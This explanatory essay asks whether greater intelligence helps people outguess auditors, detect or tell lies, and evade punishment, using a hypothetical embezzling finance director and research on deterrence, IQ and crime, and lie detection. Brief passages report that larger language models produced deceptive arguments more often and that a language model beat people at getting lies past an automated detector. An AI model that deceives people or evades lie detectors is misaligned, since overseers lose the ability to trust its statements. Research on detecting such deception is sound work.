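Unlike the weather, an auditor can think about what the finance director expects him to do. Economists study this kind of reasoning with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 70 percent of the average wins.

Players who don't think about the others might pick anything, so they average about 50. Someone who expects this picks 35, which is 70 percent of 50. Someone who expects the others to pick 35 picks 24 or 25, and the next step leads to about 17. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the game's equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chose it, nobody could gain by changing their own number.

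In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), David Gill and Victoria Prowse had students play ten rounds of this game in groups of three. Students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning chose numbers closer to the equilibrium and earned more money. They also reasoned further ahead when their opponents were more able, while lower-scoring students did not. Intelligence therefore gives people an advantage over others, even among students who are all fairly able.

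But thinking further ahead is not always better. In a large group where most people pick 35, the winning number is about 24.5. A player who reasons all the way to 0 ends up further from it than the people who picked 35. The best choice is to think one step further than the others, which requires some evidence about how far they are thinking. Greco's trick with the photograph in "Understand" works because he correctly judges how far his pursuers will think. If they had suspected that he wanted to look vain, they would not have wasted time searching for a vain man's mistakes.

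### Matching pennies

In other contests, an opponent can make further reasoning useless. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 from the other player if the choices are the same and loses $1 if they differ.

Suppose the other player chooses heads 60 percent of the time, with no pattern. A matcher who has noticed this should always choose heads. She wins $1 in 60 percent of rounds and loses $1 in 40 percent, so she gains an average of $0.20 a round. Against someone who chooses heads 70 percent of the time, she would gain $0.40. If the other player decides by tossing a fair coin, she gains nothing on average, whatever she does.

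The coin-tosser is safe, but he gives up the chance to exploit the matcher's habits. That is a good trade for a player who knows that his opponent is much cleverer.

Even a perfect reasoner would need time to discover a habit. A fair coin usually gives between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses, so 100 rounds are only just enough to distinguish a coin from a player who chooses one of two options 60 percent of the time. If the finance director saw two audits a year, she would need half a century to be reasonably sure of a habit that weak. She could spot a stronger one much sooner. If an auditor had visited the same office every March for six years, she could easily predict his next visit.

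People are bad at acting randomly without help, and tend to switch between heads and tails too often. In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that exploited such patterns in matching pennies. For each of eight situations, such as the player having just won twice without switching, it stored only what the player had done the last two times. Machines this simple could beat most people over a long series of games. Exploiting crude habits evidently takes very little intelligence, although an enhanced mind could presumably find subtler ones.

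### Random audits and patrols

The finance director's first step was to work out how the auditors choose which transfers to check. If they always check transfers above $1 million, she can keep each one at $900,000. If they check a random 5 percent, she can't know which ones, but moving the whole $40 million in a single transfer gives her a 95 percent chance of avoiding a check.

A better method is to select dollars at random and check the transfers that contain them. If every dollar has a one in ten million chance of selection, the auditors will select an average of four of the 40 million stolen dollars, however she divides them up. Her chance of avoiding every check is about 2 percent, and being smarter can't raise it as long as she has to move all the money and the selection is truly random.

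She would do better to attack another part of the system. If the auditors choose which transfers to check in advance, she could bribe someone to show her the list, so they should choose after the transfers have gone through. She could also forge paperwork good enough to survive most checks. If she used many small transfers and each check had only a one in ten chance of exposing the fraud, her chance of escaping would rise from 2 percent to 67 percent. Random checks prevent her from choosing a safe place to hide the theft, but they don't help an auditor recognise a forgery.

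Police use the same defence. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), by James Pita and colleagues, describes a computer program that, from 2007, randomised the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The program scheduled officers more often where an attack would do the most harm, and it was designed for attackers who might have watched the patrols for a long time. Officers who followed the schedule didn't have to be cleverer than the attacker.

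Small departures from randomness can reveal a lot. If a patrol car never returns to a street within an hour, a burglar who watches it leave has an hour to work. Officers who find a random schedule inconvenient may return to a routine, and a very observant opponent would notice this sooner than most.

### Where better prediction would pay

Greater intelligence would help the finance director most in predicting what the auditors will select if they have strong habits, and not at all if they select at random. It might also improve her forecasts of the next few months, mainly by helping her find and use evidence that other people overlook. It would do little for her forecast of the assistant's loyalty, because that loyalty depends mostly on events that have not happened yet.

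Even a tiny advantage in prediction can be valuable to someone who can use it many times. Suppose a trader makes 10,000 independent bets of $1 at even odds and is right 51 percent of the time. She can expect to win about $200, and her chance of losing money overall is only about 2 percent. On a single bet, she would lose 49 percent of the time. Stealing from a pension fund is more like the single bet, since one failure could send her to prison. Better prediction would therefore help her more reliably in getting rich than in getting away with a crime.

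A complicated plan makes this worse, because each prediction it depends on is another chance to fail. If the theft needed seven independent predictions to come true and she was 90 percent sure of each, it would succeed only 48 percent of the time. Being 95 percent sure of each would raise that to 70 percent. An intelligent criminal might gain more by finding a plan that needed only two predictions. At 90 percent each, that plan would succeed 81 percent of the time.

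## Would a smarter mind detect lies, or tell better ones?

People do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed strangers' statements without training or equipment. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The judges were right 54 percent of the time. They leaned towards believing people, recognising 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Police officers and others who assess honesty for a living did no better than anyone else. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed tended to look deceptive, even when they were telling the truth.

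In 2008, the same two psychologists searched 247 samples for unusually good lie detectors. A judge with real skill should do well on different sets of speakers. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) puts the reliability of judges' scores at 0.13, where 0 would mean pure luck and researchers usually want about 0.7. This suggests that hardly anyone is consistently good at judging. The reliability of speakers' credibility was 0.75, which means some people consistently seem honest, whoever is judging them.

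In their own first experiment, Law and colleagues asked 126 students in Sydney to judge whether Germans speaking German were lying. The students didn't understand German, and the researchers hoped this would better reveal skill at reading voices and faces. The students were right 45 percent of the time, and those who scored higher on tests of intelligence, hearing and recognising emotions were not reliably more accurate. In a second experiment, 117 Germans judged speakers of their own language and were right 56 percent of the time. One speaker misled 82 percent of the judges, while 90 percent judged another correctly.

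These experiments don't show that intelligence is useless for detecting lies. Each student judged only 12 recordings, which is too few to measure a small difference in skill, and a score that is mostly luck can't correlate strongly with anything. The samples also didn't include anyone far beyond the ordinary human range. We need to know why ordinary people fail to detect lies before we can estimate how well such a person would do.

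### Why people fail

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, or because the right signs are too weak. A smarter person could correct the first problem by learning which signs to use, but the second would limit her too. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people use clues they can see to judge something they can't, as a doctor uses symptoms to diagnose a disease.

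In the model, every clue has two correlations, one with actual lying and one with the judge's belief that the speaker is lying. For example, liars tend to give fewer details than honest people (a correlation of −0.20), and judges tend to distrust speakers who give few details (−0.37). Judges are right to use this clue, but they rely on it too heavily.

Hartwig and Bond carried out four meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones:

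1. They measured how strongly 66 clues affected judgements in 153 samples. People who seemed incompetent or ambivalent looked like liars. Eye contact mattered little (−0.15), although people in most countries name averted eyes as the main sign of lying.
2. They compared 57 of those clues with the signs of actual lying. Judges relied more on the better clues, with a correlation of 0.59. But the average clue had a correlation of about 0.25 with seeming to lie and only 0.09 with lying.
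3. They repeated the comparison in 25 samples where researchers had measured both things in the same speakers. The correlation rose to 0.72.
4. They examined how well several clues together predicted lying and judgements of lying.

The fourth analysis let them split people's accuracy into three parts:

**accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgements × match**

**0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93**

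Accuracy here is the correlation between judges' beliefs and the truth. The 0.36 measures how well the best statistical combination of clues predicts whether someone is lying. The 0.63 measures how consistently judges respond to the clues, and the 0.93 measures how closely the way they use the clues matches the best combination. People therefore have quite good intuitions about lying, despite their poor stated theories about shifty eyes.

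A judge who read these behavioural clues perfectly would score 1 on the second and third parts, for an accuracy of 0.36 × 1 × 1, or 0.36. If half the statements are lies, a standard conversion puts that at about 65 percent of judgements correct. This may be generous, because the same conversion gives ordinary people 59 percent, when they actually achieve 54.

The low figure is specific to lying. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, in which the available clues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

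However, 0.36 is the information limit only for the clues that researchers recorded. In a quarter of the studies, those clues predicted lying with a correlation of 0.65 or more, which corresponds to about 80 percent correct. An enhanced observer might also notice patterns that no researcher has recorded, and the equation assumes that judges gain nothing from these. But an earlier meta-analysis of 158 possible clues found that most had little or no connection with lying, so there is no obvious giveaway for a smarter observer to find.

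### Getting better evidence

An interviewer can change a suspect's behaviour instead of studying it more closely. Lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because the liar has to invent a story, remember it and keep it consistent. Interviewers can add to that effort by asking for the story in reverse order. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which this general approach raised accuracy from 56 percent in standard interviews to 71 percent.

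Asking people to tell their stories backwards might fail to expose an enhanced liar. The method works by using up mental capacity, and she would have plenty to spare. If she could tell her false story backwards as easily as an honest person could tell a true one, the extra difficulty wouldn't help anyone distinguish between them.

Interviewers can also hold back what they know. In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, every participant touched a briefcase, and some then stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the participants' fingerprints were on the case, the thieves and the innocent gave equally plausible explanations. When the interviewer instead asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, the thieves often denied having been near it.

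The finance director might guess why the detectives would ask such a question and admit to touching the case. To avoid revealing their evidence, they could ask every employee the same long list of questions, whatever that evidence was. She would then have to choose a story without knowing which parts they could check.

Records are better still for detecting lies, because they don't depend on how a liar behaves. If a finance director says she was at home by eight but the office door recorded her card at a quarter past nine, detectives don't need to interpret her tone of voice. Enhanced intelligence would help a detective mainly in knowing which records to look for, but it would also help a suspect remember which records exist and tell lies that fit them.

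Hartwig and Bond note that liars have wider pupils and higher voices on average. A camera or an enhanced eye might measure a pupil very precisely, but honest people's pupils also widen when they are frightened. Brain scans might detect lying more directly. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, describe promising results from scans, but warn that people can learn countermeasures that may make the technique useless in practice. Intelligence might help a suspect learn them, unless the scan measured something she couldn't control.

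### AI lie detectors

Software can compare thousands of statements and find combinations of words that no person would notice. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of attempts to detect lies in written or transcribed words. They pooled 3,653 models, from simple statistical formulas to large language models, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half the statements were lies.

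The estimate is much better than unaided human judgement but close to the results of trained people using structured methods:

| Method | Correct when half are lies |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 54% |
| Counting details that someone could check | 60% |
| Perfect use of the lens model's clues | about 65% |
| Structured analysis of what a statement contains | 70% |
| Questions that make lying harder | 71% |
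| Machine learning applied to text | 74% |

Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy at detecting lies from words alone peaks at 70 to 75 percent. More sophisticated software brought little improvement, and large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. But the language models were mostly used without training for the task, and the search for studies ended in March 2025, so we cannot infer from these results what the frontier models of late 2026 could do with good training.

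The data also make the ceiling hard to interpret. Researchers could fully verify the truth of the statements used in only 12 percent of the reports. If the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes. Other flaws make detectors look better than they are. In the most widely reused collection, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by telling the two groups of writers apart. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by about 5 points.

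Chatbots have been very uneven at detecting lies. For a 2025 study, David Markowitz and his colleagues ran 12 experiments with more than 19,000 AI personas, according to MSUToday (2025). The abstract of *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* gives a best result of 57.5 percent, for statements about feelings towards friends. When the AI judged interrogations about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the interviewees liars. It did worse than chance on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70 percent of the time.

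*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes another study in which lie-detection accuracy was barely above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 percent for testimony from real trials. Loconte and colleagues point out that researchers often use the court's verdict to decide which trial testimony was false. Software that scores well on such testimony may partly be predicting whom a court will disbelieve.

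Catching an AI system in a lie is a different problem, because engineers can examine its internal activity directly. *Caught in the Act* (2025) tested models of different sizes on deceptive arguments. In one family, the smallest model's arguments counted as deceptive 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for a larger model's. But simple detectors that used the models' internal activity were more accurate on larger models.

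### When most statements are true

A lie detector that is 80 percent accurate may not be good enough for an airport or a courtroom, because when lies are rare, most of its alarms are false. Suppose it correctly identifies 80 percent of lies and 80 percent of truths, and it checks 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies. It catches 40 of the lies and misses 10, but it also wrongly flags 190 of the 950 true statements. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17 percent, are correct. Someone who believed every statement would make 50 mistakes, compared with the detector's 200.

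The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common lies are:

| Share of statements that are lies | Correct alarms, 80% detector | Correct alarms, 99% detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 20% | 50% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 4% | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to an enhanced person who reads faces. If she were right 80 percent of the time, she could be useful when interviewing a strong suspect, who is fairly likely to be lying. But if she trusted her instincts about everyone she met, she would mistake far more honest people for liars than she would catch liars. Markowitz's AI judges had an extreme version of this problem, with accuracy falling to 15.9 percent when the proportion of lies was realistic.

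A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Running another detector with 80 percent accuracy on the 230 flagged statements would leave 70 flagged, of which 32 would be lies. Repeating the same test would help much less, because an honest person who looked nervous the first time would probably look nervous again. This is another reason to check records, which are subject to different errors than judging faces.

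### Telling better lies

The lens model suggests that a smarter mind would gain more from lying than from detecting lies. The recorded clues account for about 13 percent of the differences between liars and honest people (0.36 squared), but about 40 percent of the differences in how deceptive people seem (0.63 squared). A liar who could control those clues could therefore considerably influence how honest she seemed. She could add details, sound involved and make her story logical. She would have less control over her face, and a baby face makes people look about as honest as a detailed story does.

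The direct evidence for an effect of intelligence is weaker. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, recruited 400 adults in Poland with clear views on controversial subjects. Each person argued for their real opinion and for the opposite one, in speech and in writing. They had no time to prepare the spoken statements, but could plan and edit the written ones. Three judges read the written statements and transcripts of the spoken ones, and decided whether each expressed the person's true opinion.

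People who did better on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, told more convincing spoken lies. Their scores explained only about 3 percent of the variation in credibility, and were unrelated to how convincing their written lies were. Tests of verbal fluency, working memory and task switching added no explanatory power. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think intelligence helps mainly when a liar has to improvise.

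A 3 percent effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. If the same relationship continued far beyond the ordinary range, someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence would be about half a standard deviation above average at spoken lies, or more convincing than roughly 70 percent of people. That advantage would be useful, but far smaller than Leon Greco's power over his pursuers in "Understand".

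Two smaller studies found no link between intelligence and skill at lying. Wright and colleagues had 51 people compete for £50 prizes by giving true or false opinions face to face and judging each other. Better liars also tended to be better at detecting lies (a correlation of about 0.35), but neither skill was significantly correlated with IQ. Moritz Michels and colleagues (2020, summarised by Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues) asked 55 people for two true stories about their lives and one false one. Intelligence didn't predict who got away with the false story.

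These results conflict less than they seem to. Only 31 of Wright's participants took the IQ test, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Detecting a correlation of 0.17 would usually take about 270 people. Intelligence may have helped slightly in all three studies, or it may help only with certain lies. For example, Michels's storytellers could draw on their own experience, while the Polish speakers had to argue for views they rejected.

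Some kinds of deception depend more on working out what the other person wants. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues mention a 2005 study in which more intelligent people were better at faking a personality questionnaire to match an employer's ideal. The finance director's forged paperwork is closer to this than to an improvised speech, because she can study what auditors expect and revise her work before anyone sees it. AI could help with the wording too. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was better than people at making lies read as true to an automated detector.

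Comparisons between species suggest a longer-term link between brains and deception. In 2004, Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp compared how often scientists had seen various primates deceive each other, adjusting for how much each species had been studied. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of complex thought, deceived more often. But deceiving more often doesn't necessarily mean succeeding more often. The victims usually belong to the same species and have large brains too, so a chimpanzee may need more elaborate tricks to fool another chimpanzee. An enhanced human lying to ordinary humans would not face an equally enhanced victim.

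### If only one side could detect lies

If enhanced people could detect lies almost perfectly and ordinary people could not, the effects would extend well beyond police interviews. The evidence on human judgement makes such an ability unlikely without new measurements of the brain or body.

In court, an enhanced lawyer would know which witnesses were lying, but she would still have to convince the jury. Her knowledge would help her choose which answers to challenge and which documents to request. If the court took her word, she could discredit an honest witness by calling him a liar, and no ordinary person could tell whether she was telling the truth. The court could test her on 200 recorded statements that it already knew to be true or false, but a high score would prove only that she could detect lies, not that she would report them honestly.

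People might also listen to her selectively. For an experiment on AI lie detection, researchers collected 1,536 true and false statements about weekend plans from 768 people, according to the University of Würzburg. They trained a program that identified almost 81 percent of the lies, then showed some of the statements to 2,040 other people. Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* reports that participants were more likely to accuse someone of lying when the program had already labeled the statement a lie. Only about a third of those who had the option consulted the program.

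*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Monaro, 2026) describes a different reaction. People followed an accurate model more than an inaccurate one, but deviated from it more when it was confident, especially when it predicted a lie. Human involvement either worsened the model's results or failed to improve them. This is partly because people overestimate human lie detection and because accusing someone is socially risky. The findings are compatible, because a machine's accusation can make people more willing to accuse someone, but still less willing than the machine's accuracy would justify. An enhanced person who assessed witnesses might similarly increase accusations without persuading people in the cases where she was most certain.

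Lie detection would change bargaining even if nobody were accused of lying. Suppose an ordinary seller would accept $300,000 for a house and an enhanced buyer would pay up to $400,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $350,000. If the buyer can detect lies, she can ask whether he would refuse $301,000, see through his bluff and keep nearly all of the $100,000 between their limits. Refusing to answer wouldn't protect him completely, because a seller who really needed $390,000 would be happy to say so, and his silence would therefore suggest a lower limit. He would do better to send an agent who didn't know his limit, or to hold an auction.

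Honest people would gain something from the buyer's ability to detect lies. A seller who truly couldn't accept less than $390,000 could convince her of that, and the sale would go ahead rather than collapse over a suspected bluff. But an ordinary seller still couldn't tell whether she was honest about her own limit, so he would need written guarantees, while she could judge his honesty from a conversation.

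Undercover work would suffer most, because an undercover officer has to lie about who he is. A criminal organisation with a perfect detector could expose him with one question. The police would then have to rely on recordings, financial records and informers who never met the person with the detector. If the police alone had the detector, they could ask their own staff whether any of them worked for the criminals.

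Even an unreliable lie detector could disrupt a criminal organisation. Suppose a gang of 200 people contains two police informers and tests everyone with a detector that is right 80 percent of the time. On average, it would flag 1.6 informers and about 40 loyal members. A court would need further evidence before punishing any of them, but a gang leader might punish them all, which would remove the informers but also drive away a fifth of the gang.

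## Do smarter offenders escape the law?

A thief can avoid prison by choosing a crime that nobody notices or that the law doesn't cover. Benson-Tilsen lists the logistics of punishing very intelligent people among the ways society might fail with them. The theft becomes worthwhile for the finance director once her chance of punishment is low enough, even if she could still be caught.

### How punishment deters

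In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed treating criminals as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version of his model, a crime pays if:

**gain > chance of punishment × penalty**

Suppose the finance director can hide the $40 million well enough to keep it even if she goes to prison. Suppose also that she would accept a year in prison for $4 million. A 20-year sentence costs her the equivalent of $80 million. With a 50 percent chance of conviction, her expected cost is $40 million and she only breaks even. If her intelligence cuts that chance to 5 percent, the expected cost drops to $4 million. To deter her equally, the sentence would have to be ten times as long, or 200 years.

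No court can make her serve 200 years. If she is 40 and will live to 85, she can lose at most 45 years, which are worth $180 million to her. Even life imprisonment will therefore deter her only if her chance of conviction is above about 22 percent ($40 million ÷ $180 million). Fines are limited too, because nobody can pay more than they own.

Legislators usually stop well short of these limits. If fraud carried the same sentence as murder, a fraudster would have little to lose by killing a witness. Harsher sentences also do more damage when a court convicts an innocent person, and they can make juries reluctant to convict, which further lowers the chance of punishment.

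Many real offenders don't calculate like this, because they are teenagers, or are drunk or angry. An enhanced person would probably fit Becker's model better than they do. A real threat of punishment should deter her well, but she should hardly be deterred by a threat she can tell is empty.

### Who ends up in the records

On average, convicted people score lower on intelligence tests than everyone else. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the gap at 8 to 10 points and the correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour at about −0.20.

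*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), one of the largest studies, linked the court records of 700,514 Swedish men to the cognitive tests they took for military service at about 18. Among the brothers in the study, men with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 on a nine-point scale and the others averaged 5.2, a gap of roughly 10 IQ points. Part of this gap comes from the families the men grew up in, since the link was only about half as strong when the researchers compared full brothers. Errors in the test exaggerate that drop, and Frisell and colleagues conclude that childhood environment doesn't explain most of the association.

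Among the most intelligent people, crime may stop falling as intelligence rises. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, found that recorded crime among Finnish men born in 1987 fell fairly steadily as intelligence rose, though the trend curved somewhat among the very lowest and very highest scorers. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, describes the decline as levelling off or even slightly reversing at the top. Quartz quotes Schwartz as saying that crime in the top group was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores.

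The Finnish records cover ages 15 to 21, when hardly anyone has the access needed to embezzle from a pension fund. They are informative about fights and burglaries but would miss most of the crimes in which intelligence is an advantage.

### Are smarter offenders caught less often?

All these records have a more basic problem, because they include a crime only if someone reported it and the courts convicted the right person. Frisell and colleagues suspect that less able offenders are easier to identify, less deceptive, and worse at handling interrogations and trials. The differential detection hypothesis holds that clever people appear less often in crime records partly because police are less likely to catch them when they offend.

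To test whether smarter offenders escape the law, researchers ask people about their crimes, including those the police missed. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared two groups of 13-year-old delinquents from Dunedin, New Zealand. One group was known to the police, and the other had no police record but admitted to offences of similar number and seriousness. If clever children were better at avoiding the police, the second group should have had higher IQs. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both scored below children who weren't delinquent.

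This is good evidence that the IQ gap among young teenagers isn't just a product of who gets caught. It is weaker evidence about adults, because few 13-year-olds plan their crimes carefully, and being smart doesn't help a boy much once a shopkeeper has seen him steal.

Two American studies support the hypothesis. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used Add Health, a survey that has followed a large group of American adolescents into adulthood, and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) found that delinquents who did better at school were also less likely to be arrested, even after allowing for self-control and delinquency.

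A lower chance of arrest doesn't prove skill at evasion, though. Someone who does well at school may live on a street with few patrols, commit crimes indoors, or seem respectable enough for an officer to let them off with a warning. Yun and Lee (2013), in *IQ and Delinquency*, designed their analysis of Add Health data to account for this. They looked only at persistent delinquents, all of whom had committed offences that could lead to arrest, and examined whether neighbourhood disadvantage altered the effect of verbal IQ on arrest. If a higher verbal IQ reduces the chance of arrest only in neighbourhoods with little policing, much of the protection comes from the neighbourhood.

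Most researchers don't think evasion explains the whole IQ gap. Stewart-Williams accepts that brighter criminals are better at avoiding arrest, but argues that brighter people rarely appear in the statistics mainly because they commit fewer crimes. He suggests that they have more self-control, think further ahead and have better lawful opportunities. The last reason could apply strongly to an enhanced person, who might be able to earn $40 million legally. But thinking ahead discourages crime only when the likely consequences for the offender are bad.

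*What is the effect of IQ on offending?* (Mears and Cochran, 2013) used a long-running American survey of young people and found less offending at both low and high IQ levels than in the middle. It includes the caveat that intelligence and family background overlap so much that statistical methods may not be able to separate their effects.

### Offenders with very high IQs

The criminologist James Oleson (2016) has studied people much closer to the top of the range. *Criminal Genius* describes his survey of 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and a comparison group of 756 with an average of 115.4. For each of 72 offences, from abusing work privileges to homicide, both groups said whether they had ever committed it, how often, and whether it had led to an arrest or conviction.

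According to Quartz, the high-IQ group reported higher crime rates for 50 of the 72 offences, and significantly fewer convictions per offence. The share of people who had ever committed a white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points for every ten IQ points. But the category included copying copyrighted material, which very few people of any intelligence go to prison for.

The results for violence are mixed. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) found that the high-IQ group reported more arrests for violent crimes than the comparison group but fewer convictions. Marvelli (2017), reviewing Oleson's book, describes lower rates of arrest, prosecution and sentencing for all offences together. These findings can both be true, because people who are better at avoiding arrest can still be arrested more often if they commit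 more crimes. Someone who commits ten assaults with a 10 percent chance of arrest each time can expect one arrest, while someone who commits four with a 20 percent chance can expect 0.8.

The way Oleson found his participants makes all these comparisons shaky:

- The high-IQ group came from an exclusive high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons, while the comparison group were students on a distance-learning course and included no prison sample.
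- The high-IQ group answered in 1997 and the others in 2004.
- Oleson had to estimate some IQs from achievement tests, education or occupation.
- The comparison group was itself a standard deviation above the general average.

Including prisoners in only one group inflates that group's crime rate. It should also inflate its conviction rate, since every sentenced prisoner has at least one conviction. The low number of convictions is therefore harder to dismiss than the high number of crimes. However, the prisoners may have admitted to many offences that the police never discovered, which would lower their convictions per offence.

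These results also depend on participants telling the truth. Self-reports usually agree fairly well with official statistics, but one participant claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders. Nobody can check this claim without solving the murders, and a man who wants to seem like a criminal mastermind has a reason to exaggerate.

The interviews are more useful for understanding motive, which is often left out of the argument about enhanced minds even though the argument depends on it. *High-IQ Crime*, a set of slides for a talk by Oleson, quotes a member of the high-IQ society who thought geniuses mostly break the law for the same reasons as everyone else. The member added that very intelligent people sometimes lose respect for laws because they see the hypocrisy of those who make them. Others described growing up isolated. Enhanced children with no intellectual equals might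 develop the same weak ties to other people, although isolated people can also be law-abiding.

### Escaping without breaking the law

The safest way for a clever person to escape a rule is to obey its wording while defeating its purpose. A 1992 trade by the computer maker Compaq shows how this can work.

Compaq had made a large profit by selling shares in another company and would owe tax on it. Twenty-First Securities, an investment firm, suggested a way to use the foreign tax credit. This credit exists so that people don't pay tax twice on the same income. If the Netherlands takes $15 from an American's dividend, the American can subtract $15 from their US tax bill. The trade had four steps:

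1. Compaq bought ten million certificates for shares in the oil company Royal Dutch just before the right to a dividend expired. They cost $888.5 million, including fees.
2. About an hour later, it sold them without the right to the dividend for $867.9 million, a loss of about $20.7 million.
3. It received the dividend of $22.5 million, minus $3.4 million in Dutch tax.
4. It subtracted the $3.4 million from its US tax bill and set the loss on the shares against its earlier profit.

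Before any US tax, Compaq was about $1.5 million poorer. The dividend and the loss nearly cancelled out on its US tax return, so together they added only about $0.6 million to its tax bill, while the credit cut the bill by $3.4 million. Compaq therefore finished about $1.3 million ahead after owning the shares for roughly an hour.

The profit existed because the dividend was worth the full $22.5 million before US tax to Compaq, but only $19.2 million to a shareholder that paid no US tax and so couldn't use the credit. No step was secret or false, and each made sense under the rules, but legislators had not created the credit so that companies could buy it by holding shares for an hour.

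The tax authorities challenged the trade, and the US Tax Court agreed in 1999 that it had no real purpose apart from tax. An appeals court reversed that decision in Compaq's favor in 2001. By then, Congress had closed the gap. A law passed in 1997 allows the credit only to owners who hold the shares for at least 16 days around the dividend, which exposes them to a real risk that the price will fall.

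This kind of escape spreads more easily than skill at burglary. One expert can find a gap in the law and sell it to hundreds of clients who couldn't have found it. Another American company, IES Industries, made similar trades on the advice of the same firm. An enhanced tax lawyer could therefore cost a government more than an enhanced thief, and detectives could do nothing about it.

Governments can respond with broad standards as well as narrow rules. In 2010, Congress wrote into law a general requirement that certain transactions meaningfully change a taxpayer's position apart from tax and have a substantial purpose besides tax. Such a standard is harder for a clever adviser to plan around, because a judge can reject a scheme that nobody foresaw. But it also makes it harder for honest businesses to know what the law allows, and an enhanced adviser might be very good at inventing respectable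 purposes.

Computer scientists have tried to automate both sides of this contest. In 2015, Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues described a program that evolved tax schemes and audit rules together. The program kept schemes that saved tax without attracting an audit, and audit rules that flagged the schemes. In 2022, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, an AI system that would search tax law for shelters so that officials could close them before taxpayers used them.

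The same search would be just as useful to a tax adviser. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in 2021 that software companies can patch a flaw quickly, while changing a tax law can take years. Congress took five years after Compaq's trade to close that gap. If AI found a thousand gaps in a week, officials would have to decide which to close first, and some of the people profiting from them would lobby to keep them open.

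### What catches brilliant offenders

In 1924, two exceptionally able students in Chicago, Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, murdered a 14-year-old boy, partly to prove that they could commit a perfect crime. Leopold dropped his glasses near the body. The frame had an unusual hinge, and the optician had sold only three such pairs in the city. The two men said they had spent the day driving in Leopold's car, but the Leopolds' chauffeur told the police that the car had been in the garage. Loeb confessed, Leopold confessed soon after, and each accused the other of striking the blows.

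Greater intelligence might have prevented some of these failures. A more careful murderer would have checked his pockets and asked about the car. But the murderers had to avoid every mistake, because the police needed only one good lead. Suppose a crime involves 50 separate details and the offender has a 2 percent chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is 64 percent. If greater intelligence cuts the risk for each detail to 0.2 percent, the overall chance falls to about 10 percent.

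Accomplices are harder to control, because their decisions depend on their own fears and quarrels. If three people know about a theft and each has a 3 percent chance of talking in any given year, the secret has a 40 percent chance of lasting ten years. The finance director could work alone, but she would have to forge every document and open every account herself.

Relatives can identify even an offender who works alone. Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who entered Harvard at 16, sent or planted 16 bombs over 17 years and left false clues for investigators. The FBI identified him only after the *Washington Post* published his manifesto in 1995 and his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing. Kaczynski's intelligence probably helped him stay free for so long, but he also used it to write a distinctive manifesto that he insisted on publishing.

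Physical traces can survive until new methods reveal more than the offender expected. In 2018, California police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, for murders he had committed decades earlier. They identified him by comparing DNA from a crime scene with profiles that distant relatives had put on genealogy websites, which did not exist when he committed the crimes. An enhanced murderer might have guessed that future science would use anything he left behind, but he couldn't have removed traces he didn't know about.

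Careful planners can also be caught through bad luck. One prisoner in Oleson's survey was an unemployed management consultant who had never committed a crime before he was 43. He carried out what he called a feasibility study and then robbed three banks. The police caught him at the third, which he had already decided would be his last. He said detectives told him that they would probably never have caught him if he had escaped that day.

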